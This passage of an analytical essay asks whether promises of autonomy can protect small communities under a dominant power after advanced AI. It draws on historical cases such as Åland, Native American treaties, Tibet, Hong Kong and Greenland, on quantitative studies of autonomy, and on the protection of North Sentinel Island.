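Medieval lending provides an example of *b* falling. *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) cites research by John Veitch, who found that medieval rulers usually honoured their debts but sometimes turned on their lenders when a more plentiful source of money appeared. Edward I of England confiscated the wealth of the Jews in the late thirteenth century, once Italian merchants had begun to operate on a larger scale. Philip IV of France did the same to the Templars in similar circumstances.

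War can also lead rulers to break promises, because it lowers *d*. A king who may lose his throne this year cares little about his credit in ten years. If *d* fell from 0.95 to 0.9 in the example, a *b* of 1 would be worth only 10, and the promise would fail. A dominant power would be less likely to break a promise for this reason, since no rival could threaten its survival, although a coup still might.

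### Autonomy from a government that expects to recover

States sometimes offer a region autonomy when they are too weak to control it. Fearon (2004), in *Why Do Some Civil Wars Last So Much Longer than Others?*, explains why rebels may refuse. In his model, shocks such as an economic crash or a political collapse occasionally weaken the central government, and the region can then rebel. Both sides would do better with a lasting division of control than with a long war. But the rebels expect the government to withdraw its concessions once it recovers, so they keep fighting while they have the chance. Peace can last only if the government expects to be weak again often enough that the threat of another rebellion keeps it from withdrawing them.

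Fearon argued in the 1990s, including in a 1998 study of how ethnic conflict spreads, that a minority may rebel early if it expects the state to grow stronger, because it doesn't believe that promises of autonomy will outlast the change. This can happen in a new state, whose army and police may still be weak when it makes its promises to minorities.

Fearon's data cover 128 civil wars between 1945 and 1999. Wars between a minority in an outlying region and state-supported migrants tended to last especially long. Fearon suggests that both sides could see that the government would remain under pressure to send more settlers, and so to break any agreement. This evidence is suggestive but doesn't test the model, because he looked for patterns first and then built the model to explain them. He says he should have set aside a third or half of the cases to check the patterns against.

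A government that became dominant would never again be weak enough to need the consent of a community inside it. The community would have to get its protection before the government became dominant, in a form the government couldn't later withdraw.

### Signals that an aggressive state can copy

A strong party might try to prove its good intentions by doing something that a party with bad intentions would lose too much by doing. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask whether the United States could do this if it were about to gain a decisive strategic advantage through AI. They worry that rivals might start a war to stop it, fearing that it would use the advantage to end their existence as independent states, which they call "trampling".

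They describe two obstacles. The first, the *power shift problem*, is that a signal has to work in a future where the United States is far stronger than it is now. A penalty that looks enormous today might be trivial if the US economy had grown many times over, and a country that no longer needed its partners might not care what they thought.

The *type shift problem* is that a state's intentions can change. New leaders may take office, and current leaders may want more once they can have it. No official has ever held as much power as a decisive strategic advantage would bring, so officials' past conduct is weak evidence of how they would use it. In Patell and Guest's model, war does a rival damage *c* and being trampled does it damage *V*. A rival that is sure the United States is restrained today will still prefer war if the chance of that restraint ending later is above *c*/*V*. If being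 trampled is 50 times as bad as war, a chance of just over 2% is enough.

Patell and Guest describe four kinds of costly signal, which differ in when the state bears the loss and whether the loss depends on its later conduct.

| Signal | When the state pays | Example | When an aggressive state can copy it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | A public pledge that voters or other states would punish it for breaking | Always, though it will then keep its word if the penalty is at least as large as its gain |
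| Sunk costs | Now, whatever it does later | Money for research on making AI systems follow a published specification | Whenever a restrained state could afford it |
| Installment costs | Later, whatever it does | Continuing to pay for that research | Whenever a restrained state could afford it |
| Reducible costs | Now, but it recovers the payment by keeping its word | Assets that a third party holds and returns only if the state behaves | Always, though it will then keep its word if it would forfeit at least as much as it gained |

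Sunk costs fail to signal restraint because an aggressive state gains more from being trusted than a restrained one does. Suppose a war would cost the United States 20, and an aggressive government would gain 100 by exploiting a trusting rival. A restrained government would pay up to 20 to reassure the rival, since it gains only by avoiding the war. An aggressive one would pay up to 120, since it would avoid the war and also gain the 100. The rival learns nothing from a payment of 20 because either government would make it. A payment of 110 wouldn't reassure the rival either, because only an aggressive government would pay that much rather than fight. Installment costs fail for the same reason.

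Tying hands and reducible costs can work, because the state loses something only if it breaks its word. In this example, the penalty would have to be at least 100 to make even the aggressive government keep its promise, and the rival then wouldn't need to know which kind of government it faced. Patell and Guest doubt that ordinary penalties could be so large. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if they gained from the breach. Other countries usually punish a broken promise by refusing to cooperate next time, which matters little to a state that no longer needs them. Leaders would still have some reason to keep their word, since they might rather be admired for their country's prosperity than rule the world as tyrants, but Patell and Guest think this is probably too weak to make a pledge credible by itself.

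A signal does separate the two kinds of state in one exceptional case. An aggressive government may be so afraid of losing its lead that it would rather fight early than leave its advantage unused. If the penalty for breaking the pledge were large enough, such a government would refuse to pledge, and its refusal would reveal that it is aggressive.

Patell and Guest also suggest changes to American institutions. The president could appoint officials with a record of caring about other countries' sovereignty, and Congress could demand a say before any first strike. Such laws need careful drafting. A 2014 bill on war powers covered combat only if it involved members of the armed forces and either lasted more than a week or was expected by the president to do so. A similar law could miss an attack by AI-derived weapons, which might involve no soldiers and be over in an hour.

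Each of these measures is weak alone, but Patell and Guest think several together might be enough to prevent a war. They are more pessimistic if rivals feel certain that the United States will gain the advantage and wants to use it. They also discuss *foreclosure guarantees*, which are steps that would make trampling impossible or very difficult.

### From rival states to small communities

Patell and Guest study how to reassure states that can still attack, before anyone is dominant. Their more hopeful conclusions depend on that setting. A rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, or expect to catch up within a few years, so it needs only enough reassurance to hold off from starting a war. A community already living under a dominant power has no such doubts, and may need protection for centuries.

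The community would face the power shift problem in its worst form, because the shift would be complete. It would face the type shift problem for as long as the dominant power lasted. In the example above, a restrained government would give up as much as 20 to reassure a rival, because a war would lose it 20. With a community of 3,000 farmers, it would have no war to avoid and so would not give up anything for that reason.

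An aggressive power that had become dominant, however, would no longer need to deceive a small settlement, because it could take the settlement's valley by force. Before it was dominant, it had reason to copy a restrained state's signals so that rivals would not attack it. If a dominant power went to real trouble to reassure the settlers, that would give them better evidence of its intentions than the same gesture would have given a rival earlier. It might still be lying to please its own citizens or to keep cooperation it found useful. Even a sincere gesture shows only what the power wants now, so the settlers would also have to worry about its next leaders.

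Communities might also benefit from promises that a rising power makes to its rivals. Patell and Guest suggest writing respect for sovereignty into the specifications of American AI systems. But sovereignty belongs to states, so a rule against interfering with other governments would not protect a small community in Pennsylvania or Tibet, and might even discourage outsiders from helping it. For the promises to cover small communities, negotiators would have to name them as beneficiaries while the rivals still had some leverage, and the rivals might not want to protect dissenting communities of their own.

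### Strong parties that bound themselves

Rulers have sometimes made promises that people trusted enough to risk large sums on. North and Weingast's example is England after the Glorious Revolution of 1688, when Parliament replaced James II with William and Mary. They argue that a ruler can make promises credible by building a record of keeping them or by accepting rules that prevent the ruler from breaking them. They found the first method very rare, because rulers short of money eventually broke their promises.

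The earlier Stuart kings were notoriously bad debtors. In 1617, James I borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year at 10%. When the year was up, he paid the interest, kept the principal and demanded a renewal. The lenders did not get their principal back until 1628.

After 1688, the Crown needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of its loans, and Parliament could check how it spent the money. Kings could no longer dismiss judges at will. The Bank of England handled the government's loans from 1694 and would have had to stop payments at once if the government had stopped paying interest. Lenders responded quickly, and government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697.

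Historians dispute how much of this the revolution caused. *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?* (2012) reports critics' objections that the most important reforms came gradually before 1688, and that neither interest rates on government debt nor the enforcement of property rights improved sharply afterwards. The paper still credits constitutional reforms, though not the ones North and Weingast emphasised.

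If North and Weingast are broadly right, the Crown kept its promises partly because it needed money and feared removal. Parliament gave William enough money to fight a major war against France in return for new powers, and the English had dethroned two kings within living memory. North and Weingast add that the revolt against Charles I would probably have failed if he had had a standing army, as the kings of France and Spain did. A dominant power with automated forces would have a far better army than any of these kings and would not need loans.

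The political scientist G. John Ikenberry makes a similar case about states in *After Victory* (2001). He examines the settlements after the great wars that ended in 1815, 1918 and 1945, and argues that a victor can gain by limiting its own power through institutions. Weaker states then accept its leadership more willingly, so it spends less on coercion, and the institutions may still serve its interests after its lead shrinks. After 1945, the United States joined alliances and economic institutions that gave its partners a regular voice in its decisions. Its open political system also let them lobby in Washington and see what the government was planning.

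American commitments to allies early in the Cold War are an encouraging precedent, because the United States was much stronger than its partners. But it wanted their help against the Soviet Union, and it couldn't expect to produce such a large share of the world's output forever. A dominant power after advanced AI wouldn't need allies, and if it expected its lead to last, it would have no reason to prepare for a time when it was weaker.

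Divided institutions have a better chance of surviving dominance, because they don't depend on anyone outside. After 1688, the Crown could propose spending but only Parliament could approve it, and the courts were independent of both. North and Weingast add that Parliament didn't attack property as the king had, partly because it had destroyed the central administration that enforced such attacks in 1641, and many interests would have opposed building a new one, since even a small one could grow. A dominant power could likewise divide control of its forces among several bodies. But an executive with capable AI systems might replace a missing bureaucracy before anyone had organised to stop it.

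Divided institutions also protect some people much better than others. Stasavage (2002), in *Credible commitment in early modern Europe*, argues that giving several bodies a veto may make a government's promises more credible, but that this depends on the partisan interests in the society. Parliament represented England's lenders well but not its Catholics. Under an Act that came into force in 1700, Catholics who refused the required oaths could not inherit or buy land, and those who kept schools risked life imprisonment. Parliament, the Crown and the courts could all have resisted such a law, but none had much reason to. A religious settlement under a dominant power would need at least one body with a veto to have its own reason to protect the settlement.

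## The record of treaties, minority guarantees and autonomous territories

When no institution inside a state has its own reason to protect a minority, treaty-makers have sometimes looked for one outside the state that does. Their largest attempt followed the First World War, when new borders left more than 20 million people in central and eastern Europe as minorities.

### The League of Nations and its petitions

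Poland signed the first minority treaty in June 1919, and more than a dozen other states accepted similar duties. Poland promised its minorities equality before the law, freedom of religion, the right to run schools at their own expense and, where they were numerous enough, state primary schooling in their own language. Poland recognised the main promises as fundamental laws that no statute could override, and could change them only with the agreement of a majority of the League of Nations Council. Council members could take disputes to the Permanent Court of International Justice.

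The minorities themselves could only send petitions. League officials rejected any that were anonymous, used violent language or asked for secession. They sent the rest to the accused government for comment, and then a committee of three Council members decided in private whether to raise the matter with the full Council. Petitioners could not appear at any stage. Very few of the hundreds of petitions reached the Council's agenda, because governments rarely wanted to offend an ally over its treatment of a minority.

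The system worked best in Upper Silesia, an industrial region divided between Germany and Poland. Their 1922 convention let people there petition the Council directly, and Franz Bernheim did so in May 1933 after his employer dismissed him because he was Jewish. Germany conceded that its laws could not override the convention. It largely kept its anti-Jewish legislation out of the region until the convention expired in July 1937, and then imposed that legislation there. Germany had left the League in 1933, so fear of the Council can't fully explain the delay. Germany probably waited partly because the convention also protected Germans on the Polish side of the border.

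Elsewhere the guarantee weakened quickly. Poland resented having duties that Italy and most of Germany did not have, and in September 1934 it announced that it would stop cooperating with League supervision. Britain, France and Italy objected but took no further action.

Few of the treaties promised self-government. In one that did, Czechoslovakia agreed to give the Ruthenians, a Slavic people in its far east, their own assembly and the "fullest degree of self-government" compatible with the unity of the state. The treaty set no deadline, and the government delayed for 19 years, until the autumn of 1938, when Germany was breaking the country up.

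### Åland

The Åland Islands lie between Sweden and Finland. When Finland became independent in 1917, the Swedish-speaking islanders wanted to join Sweden. Finland offered them autonomy instead, and in 1920 it arrested two leaders of the movement for treason. In June 1921 the Council of the League of Nations awarded the islands to Finland, but with conditions. Its investigators had recommended letting the islanders vote on leaving if Finland refused to guarantee their language and land.

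Finland and Sweden then agreed terms specific enough for almost anyone to check:

- Schools that received public money would teach in Swedish.
- If a landowner sold to an outsider, the islanders could buy the land instead.
- People who moved in from the rest of Finland could vote in local elections only after five years.
- Finland's president would choose a governor whom the speaker of the islands' parliament accepted or, failing that, one of five candidates whom the parliament named.

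Finland had to forward any complaint from the Åland Islands' parliament to the Council of the League of Nations. In a separate convention, ten states agreed to keep the islands neutral and unfortified.

The first three terms blocked the usual ways a minority can be swamped even when no one's civil rights are violated. The League dissolved in 1946 and no other body took over its guarantee, yet Åland's autonomy survived. Finland can now legally change it only if two thirds of the islands' parliament agree. The University of Helsinki's *Autonomy has allowed Åland to prosper*, written for the centenary, notes that states are rarely keen to give regions legislative power, because some regions have later broken away.

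Finland had several reasons not to worry about Åland. Swedish speakers on the mainland had seats in parliament and often in government, and Sweden was a friendly neighbour that cared about the result. The islands have about 30,000 people and few natural resources. Their main value to an outside power was military, and the ten-state convention reduced that value.

### Treaties between the United States and Native nations

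The United States ratified about 370 treaties with Native nations before Congress ended the practice in 1871. One of them, the Medicine Lodge treaty of 1867, gave the Kiowa, Comanche and Apache a reservation in what is now Oklahoma. The United States could take any of that land only if three quarters of the tribes' adult men signed.

In 1892 federal commissioners obtained an agreement to sell tribal land. The tribes said the commissioners had used fraud and collected too few signatures. Congress approved the sale anyway in 1900, and the government opened about two million acres to settlers. Lone Wolf, a Kiowa leader, sued. In *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903), the Supreme Court held that Congress could break a treaty with a tribe and that judges had to presume Congress had acted in "perfect good faith". The Court declined to examine the fraud allegations.

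The clause was unambiguous, but the only court that could enforce it refused to. An 1868 treaty had reserved the Black Hills for the Sioux under the same three-quarters rule, but Congress took the hills in 1877 after prospectors found gold there. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of more than $100 million in compensation, which the Sioux refused because they wanted the land.

More than a century after *Lone Wolf*, the Court gave a treaty promise some force in *McGirt v. Oklahoma* (2020). It ruled five to four that Congress had never abolished the reservation it had promised to the Muscogee (Creek) Nation in the 1830s, so Oklahoma had no power to try a Native man for a serious crime there. The state had prosecuted such cases for generations, but the majority held that long practice could not replace an act of Congress. Oklahoma's courts soon applied the reasoning to other nations'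 reservations, which together cover much of the eastern half of the state.

Despite the ruling, Congress can still abolish the reservation if it says so clearly. The Court also narrowed the ruling's effect within two years. In *Oklahoma v. Castro-Huerta* (2022), again by five votes to four, it held that a state may prosecute non-Natives for crimes against Natives on a reservation. The one justice who had joined the Court since the earlier ruling voted with the majority.

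### The Seventeen Point Agreement on Tibet

Chinese troops defeated the small Tibetan army in October 1950. Tibet appealed to the United Nations, but the General Assembly postponed discussion of the appeal. In May 1951 Tibetan delegates in Beijing signed the Seventeen Point Agreement. They signed under pressure and, according to the later government in exile, without authority.

Under the agreement, Tibet accepted that it belonged to China and gave up its army and foreign relations. In return, Beijing promised regional autonomy and said it would protect the monasteries, leave Tibet's political system and the Dalai Lama's powers unchanged, and not force reforms. But the autonomy was to be under Beijing's "unified leadership", and another point set up a military and administrative committee to carry out the agreement. The agreement did not provide for a judge to decide which point took priority,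 and it did not define Tibet's borders.

For several years, Beijing left most of the old system in Lhasa alone, apparently because Mao Zedong thought the Party did not yet have the material base or local support to carry out the agreement in full. He wrote this in an instruction in April 1952. Chinese engineers finished two roads to Lhasa at the end of 1954. From the mid-1950s, officials imposed land reform on Tibetans further east, whom Beijing considered outside the agreement. Those Tibetans revolted, and many fled to Lhasa. Beijing postponed reform in central Tibet, but an uprising began in Lhasa in March 1959. The Dalai Lama escaped to India, and China dissolved his government that month.

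China's restraint in Tibet lasted while it was weak there, so that restraint is poor evidence that China ever meant to keep the promise. China could also value holding Tibet for reasons other than wealth. Siroky and Cuffe, in *Lost Autonomy, Nationalism and Separatism*, describe Tibet as not economically vital to China, but think that holding it firmly shows that the regime can resist foreign pressure.

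### Hong Kong

Britain and China had more time to write their agreement. In the Joint Declaration of 1984, China promised that after it took over Hong Kong in 1997, the territory would have a "high degree of autonomy" in everything except defence and foreign affairs. It would keep its capitalist system, its civil liberties and its own courts, including a final court of appeal, for 50 years.

The Declaration was a binding treaty, but it provided no court or arbitrator. China wrote the promises into a Basic Law for the territory, and kept the final power to interpret that law, as well as the power to amend it and to add certain national laws to it. Beijing first used its power to interpret the law in 1999, after Hong Kong's highest court gave many mainland-born children a right to live in the territory.

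The guarantee still offered some protection in 2003, when about half a million people marched against a national security law proposed by Hong Kong's government. A pro-business party then withdrew its support, and the government shelved the bill. In 2019 even larger protests, some violent, stopped a bill to allow extradition to the mainland. This time Beijing bypassed the territory's institutions, and in June 2020 China's legislature imposed a national security law that overrides local law. The following February, Hong Kong's highest court held that it had no power to strike the law down.

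In 2021 Beijing cut the share of directly elected seats in Hong Kong's legislature from half to less than a quarter and introduced vetting of candidates. Hong Kong passed a further security law of its own in 2024. In December 2025, the Democratic Party, once the largest opposition party, voted to dissolve, and a court convicted the newspaper publisher Jimmy Lai of colluding with foreign forces. Hong Kong still has its own currency, customs and commercial courts, but residents can no longer organise a serious opposition.

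Britain declared China to be in breach of the Declaration, and the United States sanctioned officials, but Britain could not keep its promise as guarantor in Hong Kong. The British measure that helped residents most was a new visa, which more than 150,000 of them have used to move to the United Kingdom.

Hong Kong's economy was about 18% the size of the mainland's in 1997 and a little over 2% in 2020. This decline fits the theory that the stronger side becomes less likely to keep a promise as it gains less from keeping it. But it doesn't show that Beijing acted for this reason, because Hong Kong was still a major channel for foreign capital, and the 2019 protests are a more direct explanation.

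### Greenland

Greenland has about 57,000 people and belongs to the Kingdom of Denmark. Under the Self-Government Act of 2009, it controls its minerals and most domestic matters, while Denmark handles defence and most foreign policy and pays a grant that covers roughly half of the Greenlandic government's budget. The Act recognises Greenlanders as a people with a right to self-determination, and it makes Greenland one of the few autonomous territories with a written procedure for becoming independent. Greenlanders make the decision, although Denmark's parliament must consent to the final terms.

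In January 2025, shortly before returning to office, Donald Trump refused to rule out military or economic force to acquire Greenland. The United States was Denmark's most powerful ally and already had wide military rights on the island under a 1951 agreement. A poll that month found that 85% of Greenlanders did not want to join the United States. After elections in March, four of the five parties in Greenland's parliament formed a coalition to present a united front.

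The dispute escalated sharply in January 2026. Several European countries sent small numbers of troops to Greenland. Trump then announced tariffs on Denmark and seven other countries, which would start at 10%, rise to 25% in June and remain until the United States could buy the island. European governments discussed retaliation, share prices fell, and some members of Trump's own party objected. Four days after the announcement, Trump ruled out using force. Later that day he dropped the tariffs, citing a "framework" for a deal that he had discussed with the head of NATO. The American, Danish and Greenlandic governments then held talks.

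Denmark's promise to Greenlanders binds only Denmark. For protection from the United States, they relied on allies that could make a seizure damaging to the United States, and on Americans who did not want one. It is hard to tell which mattered more. The episode also shows that a guarantor can become a threat, as the United States had been Greenland's main protector since the Second World War.

### What usually happens when states grant or withdraw autonomy

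In *Territorial Autonomy in the Shadow of Conflict*, Cederman, Hug and colleagues (2015) followed hundreds of ethnic groups around the world from 1946 to 2009 and recorded whenever one began an armed conflict over territory. Their data cover about 23,500 *group-years* (one group observed for one year) and 136 new conflicts.

| Position of the group | Group-years | New conflicts | Conflicts per 1,000 group-years |
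|---|---|---|---|
| Has a share of central government | 7,926 | 13 | 1.6 |
| Has regional autonomy only | 5,073 | 23 | 4.5 |
| Has neither | 10,490 | 100 | 9.5 |

These raw rates could reflect other differences between the groups. After adjusting for group size, national income and several other factors, Cederman and colleagues found that autonomy reduced the odds of a first conflict by about three quarters. For groups that had already fought the government, the estimated reduction in the odds of another conflict was only about a quarter and could easily have been due to chance. A share of central government still lowered the odds after a war. Groups that had lost their autonomy in the previous two years had about six times the odds of rebelling.

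Siroky and Cuffe studied this last effect more closely, using data on 324 groups in 100 countries, taken every five years from 1960 to 2000. Earlier research had usually compared autonomous groups with all others. Siroky and Cuffe separated groups that had lost autonomy from those that had never had it, and concluded that groups that had lost it were about twice as likely as other groups to pursue secession. A group that has lost autonomy has a grievance, and it often still has the leaders and organisations it developed while governing itself. It also has less reason to believe the government's next offer.

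One example is Kosovo, whose autonomy Serbia's leader, Slobodan Milošević, ended in 1990. The organisations that Kosovo's Albanians had built up helped them resist, and NATO's 1999 bombing campaign was crucial to their eventual success. In Sudan, the government seized southern oil fields in the early 1980s and abolished the south's autonomy in 1983. After a very long war, South Sudan became independent in 2011.

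The direction of cause is uncertain, since governments may withdraw autonomy from groups that already seem likely to secede. Siroky and Cuffe checked the order of events, but admit they can't be sure in every case. Some of their dates are also debatable. For example, they record Tibet as losing its autonomy in 1949, before the Chinese army arrived.

Germann and Sambanis (2020), in *Political Exclusion, Lost Autonomy, and Escalating Conflict over Self-Determination*, studied a larger set of movements, including many peaceful ones. Groups that had lost autonomy within the past two years were roughly ten times as likely as others to begin a peaceful campaign for self-rule in a given year. Campaigns already under way were also much more likely to turn violent after such a loss. The study's measure of lost autonomy includes lost independence and some border changes as well as withdrawn autonomy.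 It leaves out cases where a state reduced a group's autonomy without ending it, so it would exclude most of what Beijing did to Hong Kong.

All these studies measure conflict, not whether communities govern themselves. A community can be peaceful because its autonomy works or because it has no hope of winning a fight. *Territorial Autonomy and the Tradeoff between Civil and Communal Violence* raises the possibility that autonomy reduces rebellion against the state but provokes fighting over who controls the regional government.

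### Would the survivors have survived anyway?

Survival rates for autonomy arrangements look encouraging. The Global Observatory reports that since 1945, only two of 21 arrangements in which an otherwise centralised state gave autonomy to one ethnic region have failed. These were South Sudan and Crimea, whose autonomy within Ukraine ended when Russia annexed it. *Post-Soviet Territorial Autonomy* (Osipov, 2025) counts 38 autonomous territories in the former Soviet Union and finds that their own states have formally abolished only two, Nagorno-Karabakh and South Ossetia.

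Osipov studies why the legal form of autonomy survives and does not measure how much power the territories have. Of the 38 territories, 32 are in Russia, an authoritarian state. In another three, autonomy exists only in law because the state that grants it doesn't control the territory. A region can keep its name, flag and parliament after losing the ability to make any decision the capital dislikes.

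Even real autonomy may survive only because nobody wanted to end it. Suppose states seriously try to end a share *w* of all autonomies, and the guarantees defeat a share *h* of those attempts. The share that survives is

1 − *w*(1 − *h*)

Osipov's figures give a survival rate of 36 out of 38, or about 95%, but that rate alone doesn't show how well the guarantees worked. It would be the same if states had attacked half of the autonomies and the guarantees had defeated almost 90% of the attacks, or if states had attacked only 5% of the autonomies and the guarantees had never worked.

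Cederman and colleagues address a different kind of selection. Governments may offer autonomy to the groups most likely to rebel, which would make autonomy look less effective at preventing war than it is. To correct for this, they used the fact that Britain often ruled its colonies through local authorities while France centralised. As a result, large groups in former British colonies are more likely to have autonomy today than similar groups in former French ones, for reasons that arguably have little to do with their readiness to fight. With this correction, autonomy's estimated effect in preventing conflict became much stronger. But the link between colonial rule and autonomy today was only weakly significant, and the method can't show whether states keep autonomy only where it doesn't bother them.

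A better test is how the stronger side acted when it clearly wanted to do what the guarantee forbade. Germany in 1933 and Hong Kong's government in 2003 both held back. The United States went ahead in the Black Hills in 1877 and on the Kiowa reservation in 1900, as did China in Tibet in 1959 and Hong Kong in 2020. In January 2026 Trump backed down over Greenland, at least for now.

In each case where the stronger side held back, it had something to lose. Germany had a minority of its own across the border, Hong Kong's government lost a partner it needed to pass the bill, and the United States faced retaliation from its largest trading partners. Åland's autonomy has been a great success, but it is hardly a test, because no Finnish government since 1921 has seriously tried to abolish it.

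### Five factors compared

| Case | Outside guarantor | Value to the stronger side | Courts and internal divisions | Community's means of resistance | Clarity of terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| League treaties | League Council, reluctant to act | Varied | Weak in many of the states | Petitions, and reciprocity in Upper Silesia | Good on schools, vague on self-government |
| Åland | League, Sweden and a ten-state convention | Low once unfortified | Strong, with Swedish speakers in parliament | Legal veto over changes | High |
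| Native nations | None | High wherever settlers wanted land | Strong courts that let Congress break treaties | Armed until about 1890, then legal | High in key clauses |
| Tibet | None | High, for borders and prestige | None that could stop the leadership | Distance, then revolt | Low, with conflicting points |
| Hong Kong | Britain, with no means of enforcement | High, but falling relative to the mainland | Independent courts, subject to Beijing | Protest, then emigration | Mixed, with Beijing as final interpreter |
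| Greenland | European allies, against the strongest ally | High, for location and minerals | Strong in Denmark, partial in the United States | Elections and diplomacy | High on independence |

Åland has a favourable entry in every column and Tibet in almost none, so these six cases can't show how much each factor contributes, but they rule out some simple explanations.

Clear terms weren't enough on their own. The Kiowa had a numerical rule for consent and still lost their land. Clear terms helped when someone was willing to apply them, as the Supreme Court was in *McGirt*. Even a vague clause could protect a minority if a court interpreted it in good faith. Albania closed all private schools and argued that this treated everybody equally. In 1935 the Permanent Court of International Justice advised that the closure broke Albania's promise of equal treatment, because the Greek minority depended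 on those schools and would lose its equality in practice without them.

Outside guarantors helped when they had their own stake in the result, as Sweden did in Åland and Poland did in Upper Silesia. A stake can also lead a guarantor to abuse its role, as when Germany used the complaints of German speakers in Czechoslovakia to help destroy the country in 1938. Britain cared about Hong Kong but had no practical way to make China comply.

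*Survival of the Fittest* (Anderson and Costa, 2016) reaches a related conclusion from autonomy arrangements since 1945. Controlling for democracy and wealth, it finds that an arrangement's internal structure affects its chances of survival. Its theory is that arrangements last longest when neither the centre nor the region has too much bargaining power. Åland's veto helps create such a balance. Beijing's power to interpret and amend Hong Kong's Basic Law left the territory with very little bargaining power.

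### Without rivals, workers or rebels

A dominant power would have no outside guarantor to fear, and the community's own resistance would lose most of its force. This also weakens the encouraging statistics, because a state that expects rebellion has a reason to grant autonomy and maintain it. If automated forces could end any revolt at once, a sixfold increase in the odds of revolt would not deter the state from withdrawing autonomy.

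After advanced AI, a community's economic value would protect it less reliably. Hong Kong's bankers and port gave Beijing a reason to be careful, but a power that could automate finance and shipping would need neither. It might still want the land, so the settlement would be safest if its valley had no valuable resources underground, no good site for a data centre and no strategic position, which its residents can't control. Osipov suggests that formal autonomy lasts in the former Soviet Union partly because recognising it helps governments keep people's consent. A power that no longer needed consent would lose that reason too.

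A dominant power could still have courts and internal divisions, and its agreements could still have clear terms. The best evidence of how much these safeguards achieve on their own comes from the United States after about 1890, when armed Native resistance had ended. No foreign power was going to intervene for the Kiowa, and the national economy did not need their labour. The government was close to being a dominant power within its borders, and it had independent courts, elections and hundreds of written treaties.

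The tribes fared very badly for about two generations. The government divided reservations into private plots and sold the "surplus", and Native land shrank from about 138 million acres in 1887 to about 48 million in 1934. Congress then reversed course, but in the 1950s it reversed again and ended its recognition of more than a hundred tribes and bands. It later restored recognition to many of them. The treaties didn't prevent the losses, but they survived as law, which gave later generations a basis for court claims once judges and politicians had become more sympathetic.

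Even this record may be too hopeful a guide to how a future dominant power would behave. American governments had to win elections, and after 1924 all Native people born in the country were citizens. During the Cold War, the government also worried about how its treatment of minorities looked abroad. Human officials carried out court orders and could refuse illegal instructions.

The delay also matters. Oklahoma became a state in 1907, and the Muscogee waited 113 years after that for *McGirt*. In that time, the religious settlement could lose its valley, its schools and most of its descendants before a court read its charter as the founders had meant it. *McGirt* changed who could prosecute crimes on the reservation, but it did not return any of the land the Muscogee had lost.

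## Isolated peoples and the policy of no contact

The Sentinelese live on North Sentinel, an island about ten kilometres wide in the Andaman archipelago, and they probably come as close as any human community to living under a dominant power. India claims the island and estimates its population at about 50. India has a navy and nuclear weapons, and no other state would fight it over the island. The islanders have bows and spears, but no ally or treaty. In 2018 they killed an American missionary, John Allen Chau, and the Indian police left his body on the beach.

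Using isolated peoples to think about advanced AI can easily demean them. Outsiders have greater numbers, more powerful weapons and more immunity to disease, but they are not more intelligent or worth more. An Indian official cannot out-think a Sentinelese hunter in the way a superintelligence might out-think everyone in the religious settlement. Most isolated peoples have metal tools, know that outsiders exist, and avoid them because of what outsiders did to them or their neighbours, so it is wrong to see them as survivals from the Stone Age.

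The comparison can also mislead. Infection is the main danger of contact for isolated peoples, but the settlement's members would have ordinary immunity. India and Brazil also answer to voters, courts and foreign opinion, which might not restrain a dominant power.

### How many there are, and what threatens them

Survival International's *Uncontacted Indigenous Peoples* (2025) counts at least 196 peoples and groups in ten countries who avoid outsiders and have no permanent relationship with them. More than 95% live in the Amazon countries, including 124 groups in Brazil. Other counts are lower. FUNAI, Brazil's Indigenous affairs agency, has in recent years listed 114 reported groups and confirmed 28 of them. *Are Isolated Indigenous Populations Headed toward Extinction?* (Walker, Kesler and Hill, 2016) gives a figure of "at least 50" for lowland South America.

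Much of the gap arises because sources count different things and require different amounts of evidence. Survival International follows each country's own method, so it counts Brazil's eight separate Yanomami groups as eight, but Peru's roughly 750 Mashco Piro as one people, although they also live in several groups. In 2000 it estimated that there were at least 70 isolated peoples. Its estimate has since risen because the evidence has improved, not because the number of isolated peoples has grown.

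Logging threatens nearly 65% of the groups, mining more than 40% and drug gangs more than 30%. Missionaries are trying to reach more than one in six. Survival International, which campaigns for these peoples, judges that almost half could disappear within ten years if nothing changes. It bases that forecast on an assessment of threats, because there are almost no population records for uncontacted peoples.

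### North Sentinel Island

India's protection of North Sentinel began with *The Andaman and Nicobar Islands (Protection of Aboriginal Tribes) Regulation, 1956* (1956), published in The Andaman and Nicobar Gazette. The regulation lets the islands' Chief Commissioner declare an area reserved if it is mainly inhabited by one of six listed tribes. Outsiders then need his permission to acquire land or trade there, and he can ban them from entering without a pass. Offenders face up to a year in prison, a fine of up to 1,000 rupees, or both. A notice of April 1957 declared the island a reserved area. The reserve now also covers the sea for five kilometres around it, according to a government statement to parliament reported in NDTV's *1 Confrontational Incident Reported With Sentinelese In 10 Years* (2019).

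This protection depends on the Commissioner's discretion. He can change a reserve's limits by publishing another notice, and he has the final say on whether a place lies inside it. The 1957 notice also covered Great Nicobar, where most of the Shompen people reject contact. The Indian government now plans an industrial port and other large works there, and genocide scholars warn that the project could destroy the Shompen.

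The government kept sending its own expeditions despite the ban on entry. Islanders met teams of anthropologists with arrows in 1970 and 1973, according to The Independent. In 1974 a team left gifts on the shore, including a doll and a live pig. The Sentinelese speared both, buried the pig and shot a film-maker in the thigh. The visits continued, and in January 1991 islanders waded out and took coconuts from the visitors' hands. T. N. Pandit, who led the team, recalls in Gulf Times' *Respect Sentinelese tribe, says expert* that the islanders never invited him ashore, and that a boy drew a knife when Pandit came too close.

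Malay Mail (2017) reports that the gift missions ended in 1996, when several South American governments were also turning against contact. Pandit attributes the present policy of "eyes on, hands off" to the infections that outsiders brought to the Jarawa, a neighbouring people.

Since then, the policy of leaving the Sentinelese alone has mostly meant keeping other people away from them. Arab News' *Encroaching world threatens India's last 'uncontacted' tribe* (2026) describes surprise patrols, poachers inside the five-kilometre limit, and an American who hoped to become a YouTube star and landed for five minutes in March 2025 with a can of Diet Coke and a coconut. He served 25 days in jail and paid a fine of about $161. Police arrested two fishermen near the island in February 2026. The Wave Andaman reports that some fishermen enter by accident because nothing at sea marks the boundary. In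 2006 the islanders killed two men whose boat had drifted ashore while they slept.

### Brazil since 1987

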